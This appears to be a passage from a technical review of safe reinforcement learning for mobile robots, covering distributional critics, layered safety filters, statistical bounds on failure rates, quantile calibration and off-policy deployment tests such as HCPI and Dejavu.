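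The policy receives 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for any action that the filter rejects, which also ends the training episode. The low quantiles of its return distribution therefore represent interventions, not crashes. Interventions are much more common than crashes, so the critic should have enough examples to learn these quantiles well. Kamran and colleagues trained an IQN critic with a random α in each episode and compared it with DQN, which received the same rewards, and with a rule that always took the fastest action the filter would pass. Interference is the sum of squared emergency jerks per episode:

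| Policy | Crossing time, exact sensing (s) | Interference | Crossing time, noisy sensing (s) | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest safe action | 7.7 | 84 | 7.8 | 92 |
| DQN | 20.0 | 11 | 21.4 | 14 |
| IQN, fastest α | 9.8 | 25 | 8.8 | 43 |
| IQN, most comfortable α | 11.7 | 10 | 11.1 | 26 |

IQN's advantage is a better compromise between speed and comfort. With exact sensing, its most comfortable setting needed about an eighth as much intervention as the rule and took four seconds longer. DQN needed about as little intervention as IQN, or less with noisy sensors, but crossed at roughly half the speed. Kamran and colleagues chose these α values from ten candidates after seeing the test results, so an operator who had to choose α beforehand might get worse results.

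No policy caused a collision, but the simulator cut off sensor errors at three standard deviations, the largest error the filter allows for. Physical sensors have no such cutoff, and nobody tested this combination on a physical car.

### Five layers and a person behind a door

A designer could combine these parts in the office robot. Perception software would turn sensor data into range readings, and a distributional policy such as RC-DSAC would propose an action. An alarm would lower the speed limit whenever a low quantile of the predicted return fell below a set value. A filter would then check the stopping distance and fall back to braking if the check failed.

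Researchers have tested several of these parts on physical robots, but mostly separately. RC-DSAC and the drone policy ART-IQN ran without a filter of this kind. Hsu and colleagues combined a learned policy with a learned fallback, but neither was distributional. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) ran a barrier-function filter on a mobile robot and a quadrotor. The tests of a distributional policy with a filter, and of a filter that tightens when confidence falls, were in simulation. A low-quantile alarm that tightens a filter and the complete combination both appear to be only proposals.

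To see how the layers would work together, suppose the robot is driving at 0.6 metres per second toward a half-open door one metre ahead, and a person is behind the door.

1. **Perception** shows free floor, because the door hides the person.
2. **The policy** proposes driving on at full speed. As in the earlier door example, its critic predicts a 10 percent chance of hitting somebody, for a return of −9.2. At a low α the policy might slow down by itself, but here it doesn't.
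3. **The alarm** goes off because the 5 percent quantile is −9.2 and its limit is 0. The speed limit drops to 0.3 metres per second.
4. **The filter** has no reason to intervene until the person steps out and stops 18 centimetres in front of the robot. The policy then proposes speeding up to get past. At 0.6 metres per second the robot would need 21 centimetres to stop, so the filter rejects the proposal.
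5. **The fallback** brakes from 0.3 metres per second. The robot stops after 7.5 centimetres, or after 13.5 on the wet floor, and doesn't touch the person.

Without the alarm, the robot would still have been driving at 0.6 metres per second. The filter would have braked as soon as the person appeared, but the robot would have hit them at 0.3 metres per second on the dry floor and 0.52 on the wet one. A stopping check can't prevent a collision with someone who appears inside the stopping distance.

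A filter that assumed a hidden person behind every door, as Kamran and colleagues assume hidden vehicles, would also have slowed the robot in time. It would be more reliable than the alarm because it wouldn't depend on how often simulated people step out. However, it would slow the robot at every door. The alarm could avoid that delay at doors where people rarely appear, if the critic can tell which doors those are.

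### Failures that pass through every layer

The layers protect against different failures:

| Failure | Cautious policy or alarm | Stopping filter |
|---|---|---|
| Policy steers toward a visible chair | Possibly | Yes |
| Person steps out from behind a door | If training included such people | Only beyond the stopping distance |
| Unfamiliar room | Unreliable without a novelty signal | Yes, for visible obstacles |
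| Wet floor | Not if it looks dry | Only if set for weak braking |
| Range readings arrive late | Not reliably | Only if it allows for the delay |
| Glass door that the laser misses | No | No |
| Staircase that appears as free floor | No | No |

All five layers fail at the glass door because they depend on the same range readings. Another network or a stricter threshold doesn't help unless it uses different information. Zhang, Chang and colleagues similarly argue that the sensor signals used in rules for adjusting α may be incomplete evidence of a hidden risk.

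An ultrasonic sensor can detect glass, and a contact bumper can at least stop the motors after a touch. Either should be able to stop the robot directly, without relying on the software that missed the glass door. *Physical AI* also recommends monitoring the filter's assumptions, for example by checking how old the sensor data are and how far the robot's movement differs from the model's prediction. A robot that brakes less than predicted on a wet floor could then lower its speed limit before it meets anyone.

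Some filters try to avoid perception errors by relying on a backup that uses no machine learning. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes this as much too conservative for tasks that need learned perception. Its method instead restricts normal operation so that a safe fallback remains available if perception fails. The robot still has to detect the failure, which is difficult when something like a change in the weather causes it and the images still look plausible.

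### How caution adds up

Each layer may add a safety margin without accounting for the others. For example, a robot 50 centimetres wide has 20 centimetres of clearance on each side when centred in a 90-centimetre doorway. If perception enlarges obstacles by 8 centimetres, the policy adds another 8 and the filter adds 8 more, the robot needs 24 centimetres on each side and can't enter. It could enter with any two of these margins, which total 16 centimetres.

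When Hsu and colleagues tested a physical robot with a single filter in a cluttered room, the backup policy kept steering it away from the centre, and all three runs ended unfinished. The robot reached its target after the threshold was lowered from 10 to 5 centimetres. But the lower threshold was worse on average in simulation, where the success rate was 67.8 percent at 5 centimetres, 78.6 at 10 and 76.2 at 15. In one simulated run at 15 centimetres, the backup policy steered the robot away from its target and toward a wall, where it couldn't escape.

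*Human-AI Safety* (2024), which applies filters to generative AI as well as to control, notes that a filter with an ineffective fallback has to intervene often and confines the system to a smaller set of states. For instance, if a robot's only fallback is to brake, its filter must reject speeds at which the robot could not stop in time, even if it could easily swerve around the obstacle.

Stopping can also be dangerous, for example in a current or halfway across a road. Kamran and colleagues' filter therefore accepts either a safe stop or a safe exit from the intersection. *Policy Library CBF* simulates several fallback manoeuvres at run time and uses one that is still feasible, but someone must supply a library that covers the situations the robot will meet.

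The filter also needs a rule for returning control to the learned policy. If it does so as soon as the robot has stopped, the policy may propose the same action again, and the robot will repeatedly start and brake. The designer could require a larger margin for restarting than for stopping, and have the robot call an operator after several interventions in the same place. Where waiting is dangerous, the robot should first move somewhere it can wait safely.

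## How much evidence a policy needs before deployment

Even with a cautious policy and a safety filter, an operator needs to know how often the robot will fail in the building where it will work. The most direct way to find out is to run the robot there and count the failures. Most research teams make only a few such runs, which are very weak evidence that failures are rare, even if none occur.

### What a clean record proves

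Suppose a robot fails on a fraction p of its runs. It then completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the p that makes this probability 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At any higher rate, the team would have had a more than 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. These are the limits for different numbers of runs:

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (%) |
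|---|---|
| 2 | 78 |
| 5 | 45 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 15 | 18 |
| 30 | 9.5 |
| 299 | 1 |
| 2,995 | 0.1 |

Choi and colleagues drove each policy over the office course only twice, so a policy with no collisions in those runs could still have a true collision rate of up to 78 percent. As and colleagues ran ten quadruped trials with SPiDR without a fall, which puts the upper limit on the fall rate at 26 percent. A longer series can give a similar limit even with some failures. The robot in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* collided on 4 of its 30 runs, which gives an upper limit of 28 percent on its collision rate.

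Runs that share conditions provide less evidence than independent ones. SafeAPT's robot arm made up to 120 shots without a violation, which would put the upper limit on the violation rate at 2.5 percent per shot if the shots were independent. But the shots came from eight experiments, and within each one, later shots depended on what the program had learned from earlier ones. Eight experiments without a violation put the upper limit at 31 percent per experiment. Similarly, 299 runs without a failure in one dry week don't measure how often the robot would fail on a newly waxed floor.

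Using the trial results to choose which policy to deploy also weakens the evidence. Suppose a team gives ten policies ten runs each and deploys one that had no failures. Even if every policy fails on 20 percent of runs, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one will have no failures in its ten runs.

For the office robot, 299 runs would take about nine hours of driving, which a team could finish in a few days. If one of the runs ended in a collision, the team would need 473 runs in total to show a rate below 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, a robot that makes 100 trips a day would still crash once a day on average. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs without a collision, or 38 days of continuous driving, and the team has to start over after any change to the policy.

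### Whether the predicted quantiles hold

A team can test a distributional critic's predictions without waiting for crashes. If the critic's 10 percent quantile is right, the robot's actual return should fall below it on about 10 percent of runs. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) calls this property *quantile calibration*.

To check the predicted quantile, the team freezes the policy and records the prediction at the start of each physical run. The robot must then log its rewards for long enough to calculate the return. This takes about 69 seconds for the office robot, because discounting makes later rewards negligible. The prediction should come from a separate critic trained on the finished policy, without DSAC's adjustments.

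If a 10 percent quantile is correct, there is about a 95 percent chance that between 5 and 16 of 100 runs will have returns below it. Ten runs are too few to check this. Even if the true rate of returns below the quantile were 30 percent, there would be a 15 percent chance of seeing at most one in ten runs.

An estimate of the 10 percent quantile can also be right on average while being wrong in places that matter. Suppose returns fall below it on 5 percent of runs in open corridors and 15 percent of runs past doors. An equal mix of the two gives 10 percent, but the robot would be too cautious in corridors and not cautious enough at doors. The team should check the places it worries about separately, which takes more runs.

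The critic's quantiles are only approximations, so there is no strong reason to expect them to pass a coverage check, even in the simulator where the critic trained. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that intervals taken from them therefore have no guaranteed coverage. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) makes the same point about quantile regression and adds a calibration term to the training loss.

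Another remedy is *conformal prediction*, which corrects the quantiles after training by using the errors on past runs to set a margin for future ones. Suppose a team records 99 physical runs and subtracts each run's actual return from the 10 percent quantile predicted for it. The team then lowers every future prediction by the 90th smallest difference. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its return has at least a 90 percent chance of reaching the lowered prediction.

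Gan and colleagues extended this idea to tasks with no fixed end, where nobody can observe the full return. They add up the rewards from k recorded steps and fill in the rest with a sample from the critic's distribution, so the correction still relies partly on the critic. With γ = 0.99 and k = 100, the sampled part keeps 37 percent of its weight. They report better coverage than with uncorrected quantiles on artificial problems and on Mountain Car, a simulated hill-climbing task. For a robot, the recorded steps would have to come from the physical machine, because a correction based on simulated runs restores coverage only in simulation.

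Similar checks have been published in neighbouring areas. *SentryVLA* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, predicted distances for candidate actions. Its 95 percent quantile covered 94.4 percent of held-out cases before correction and 95.0 percent afterwards, but the held-out cases came from the same set of demonstrations as the training cases. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (2022) predicted the probability that a policy would reach a user-specified target, and tested its predictions in the game StarCraft 2 and a simulation called Tamarisk.

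Nobody appears to have published how often a navigating robot's returns fell below its predicted quantiles. Choi and colleagues report only collisions and times for their physical runs, and the published results of the other physical trials of distributional policies covered here are likewise outcomes such as crashes, speeds and refusals. The low quantiles that make these robots cautious have therefore not been tested against the returns of physical robots.

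### Judging a policy from another policy's runs

Testing a new policy, the *candidate*, puts the robot at risk before anyone knows whether the policy is safe. If a trusted policy already drives the robot, recorded runs under that policy can provide evidence about the candidate.

Suppose the trusted policy slows down at a doorway on 80 percent of runs and keeps its speed on the other 20 percent. In 1,000 recorded runs, it slowed down 800 times, with 8 collisions, and kept its speed 200 times, with 20 collisions. A candidate would slow down on 60 percent of runs and keep its speed on 40 percent. Each recorded run gets a weight equal to the candidate's probability of the recorded action divided by the trusted policy's probability. The weight is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for the runs that slowed down and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for the others. The candidate's estimated collision rate is

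(8 × 0.75 + 20 × 2)/1,000 = 4.6 percent

compared with 2.8 percent for the trusted policy. This method is *importance sampling*. The floor, the sensors and the people respond to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so their probabilities cancel out of the weights. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on a simulator.

Evaluating a new policy from a trusted policy's recorded runs requires the trusted policy to act partly at random, with known probabilities. If it always slows down at a doorway, its runs don't show what would happen if the robot kept its speed. Most conventional navigation software therefore can't serve as the trusted policy unless an engineer adds randomness.

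In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used importance sampling to calculate a lower confidence bound on a new policy's average return. They turned this bound into a deployment test in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (HCPI, 2015). HCPI uses a fifth of the recorded runs to find one candidate policy, tests it on the rest, and returns it only if the bound is high enough. Separate data is important because a program that tests many candidates on the same runs will eventually find one that passes by luck.

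The bound can be calculated with any of three methods. One relies on no false assumptions but is very conservative. In 100,000 artificial trials with an allowed error rate of 5 percent, it was never wrong, so it would reject many good policies. The other two, a t-test and resampling the data, give tighter bounds but can exceed the allowed error rate.

The t-test needs particular care with costs. Weighted values often include a few very large ones, and a sample that misses them has too low an average. This makes a lower bound on return too cautious, but an upper bound on cost too optimistic. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses a t-test for an upper bound on cost, so its stated confidence may be too high when there are few recorded runs.

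The risk of accepting an unsafe policy accumulates over repeated tests. If each test is allowed an error probability of δ, the chance of accepting any unsafe policy in k iterations is limited to kδ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives this limit as a correction to the earlier 2δ. With δ = 0.075, the limit exceeds 100 percent from the fourteenth test onward and so no longer provides any guarantee.

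### Dejavu step by step

Tangri and Calliess designed a method, Dejavu, that tests simulation-trained candidates in this way and keeps a single error limit over any number of updates. It works as follows:

1. **Start with a safe policy.** The team either knows that the first policy is within the cost limit or verifies it from that policy's own runs on the real system.
2. **Train a candidate in simulation.** Training starts from the trusted policy and penalises large departures from it. The program then freezes the candidate, which must not have learned from any of the recordings used to test it.
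3. **Record and reweight.** The trusted policy keeps working on the real system. For each recorded run, the program calculates

   X = Σ γᵗ min(wₜ, w_max) cₜ

   where cₜ is the cost at step t and wₜ is the product of the weights for all actions up to that step. The cap w_max was 2.72 in the experiments.
4. **Bound the cost.** The program calculates an upper confidence bound on the average of X and adds the largest cost that could arise after the recording ends.
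5. **Deploy or refuse.** If the total is within the limit, the candidate becomes the new trusted policy and recording starts afresh. Otherwise the program collects more runs, up to a maximum, and then refuses the candidate. It can reuse the recordings to test the next one.

The bound in step 4 comes from an imaginary series of bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, gains when X is low and loses when it is high. If the true cost is at or above the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, reaching 20 is strong evidence that the cost is below the limit. Because this guarantee holds however often the team checks, they can check after each batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes. Doing so would invalidate an ordinary test designed for a fixed number of runs.

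Dejavu divides the total allowed error, 0.075 in the experiments, among all future trusted policies. Tests made under the first policy share half of it, those under the second get an extra sixth, those under the third an extra twelfth, and so on, with the fractions adding up to 1. When a candidate passes, its test's share moves to the next group, because a correct deployment uses up none of the allowed error. Another 0.025 covers the possibility that the first policy was unsafe, so if the assumptions hold, the chance of ever deploying a policy over the cost limit is at most 10 percent.

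A poor simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee. It produces worse candidate policies, so the program rejects more of them or needs more recordings to accept one.

### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot navigating among 16 hazard regions, and a small grid of slippery ice. In each test, they used a second simulator in place of the real system. For the navigation task, the robot in the second simulator had motors 10 to 30 percent stronger and joints with less damping than in training, and each of its actions took effect one step late.

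The comparison covered four methods, with 20 training runs each. One of them, constrained policy optimization (CPO), trains directly on the target system and limits how far each update can exceed the budget. Another, SPiDR, trains in simulation with its disagreement penalty and deploys every policy without testing it.

| Method | Policies over the limit | Reward | Target steps used, navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
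| CPO | Frequent | Highest | 10 million |
| SPiDR | Stayed safe | Lower than Dejavu | 0 |
| HCPI | Stayed safe | Hardly improved | 9.86 million |
| Dejavu | Within the allowed error | Highest of the safe methods | 8.65 million |

The comparison between SPiDR and Dejavu is closer than it appears in the table. SPiDR trained without target data, but Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty for each task by trying several values on the target system, and they didn't count those trials. Dejavu needed no such tuning but used 8.65 million steps across all its updates, or about 15 days of nonstop driving at the office robot's pace.

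Twenty training runs are also too few to confirm a 10 percent error rate. Even if none of them deployed an unsafe policy, the upper limit on the error rate would be 14 percent. The guarantee therefore rests on the proof, which assumes that the weights never reach the cap. In the experiments some did, and capping them left an average of 80 percent of the total weight on the running task, 92 percent on navigation and 98 percent on the ice. Removing weight can only lower the estimated cost. If 8 percent were missing at every step of the navigation task, the estimate could be too low by at most 8, which is the entire cost limit. If the missing weight is unrelated to the costs, the estimate is too low by only about 8 percent of the true cost, so the deployed policies could still be safe, as they mostly were.

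The proof also adds an allowance for costs after the recording ends. On the ice, where recordings last 100 steps, the published formula gives 36.6, far above the limit of 1.4. The program presumably left out the allowance because each episode ended after 100 steps.

### Long runs, rare accidents and changing buildings

Even small differences between two policies produce large importance weights over a long run. Suppose the trusted policy turns left or right with equal probability at every step, while the candidate turns left 52 percent of the time. After 1,000 steps, about 8 percent of runs have a weight above the cap of 2.72, and capping them removes roughly 23 percent of the total weight at that step. A candidate that behaves very differently can't pass this kind of test. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found the same weakness in importance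 sampling on Mountain Car and reduced it by adding a learned model of the returns. Tangri and Calliess decided against adding such a model because it triples the range of possible values, so every test would need more data.

The amount of data is already a problem. Tangri and Calliess prove that a test needs on average at least

2 ln(1/α) × (largest possible X − limit)/(limit − true cost)

recorded runs, if we leave out the allowance for later costs. Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the run, the limit is a 1 percent collision rate, and the candidate's true rate is 0.5 percent. With α = 0.05 and a cap of 2.72, the test needs at least 3,200 runs. A robot that makes 100 trips a day would take a month to record them, although it would be doing its normal work in the meantime.

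Dejavu's guarantee, like SPiDR's, covers only the average cost, so a policy can pass despite a rare but terrible accident. A designer could count a fall down a staircase as 1,000 collisions, but this would make the largest possible X 1,000 times larger and raise the minimum number of runs by about the same factor. Discounting also gives late accidents little weight, as it does in SOOPER's budget.

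Dejavu also assumes that conditions stay the same and that runs are independent, with starting points drawn from the same distribution. A building changes when someone waxes the floor or a new tenant moves in, and a robot that works all day starts each trip where the last one ended. Tangri and Calliess list both problems as future work. They have not tested the method on a physical robot.

### Trials, recordings or a better simulator

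Running the candidate policy itself removes the need for the weights. In the collision example, the same betting test then needs at least 1,200 runs instead of 3,200. However, the candidate would crash about six times on average during those runs, and a worse policy would crash more often.

The number of runs is almost irrelevant in a more realistic simulator. A team could complete 30,000 clean runs and show a failure rate below one in 10,000, but only for that simulator. Those runs would not reveal a hazard that the simulator models incorrectly, such as the glass door described earlier. Such simulators also need a lot of computing power, according to As and colleagues.

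| Evidence | Runs needed in the collision example | Crashes during testing | Main remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical trials of the candidate | At least 1,200 | The candidate's | Conditions that change later |
| Recordings of a trusted policy | At least 3,200 | The trusted policy's | Capped weights and changed conditions |
| A better simulator | Easily met | None on the robot | Anything the simulator gets wrong |

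A sensible team would use the better simulator first, to reject bad candidates with little effort, and then run physical trials at low speed with someone ready to stop the robot. Recordings become useful once a policy has worked safely for some time and the team wants to replace it with a slightly different one. They can't help with the first policy on a new robot, because there is no trusted policy to record. On the navigation benchmark, Tangri and Calliess used 256 of the first policy's runs to verify it before Dejavu could test any other policy.
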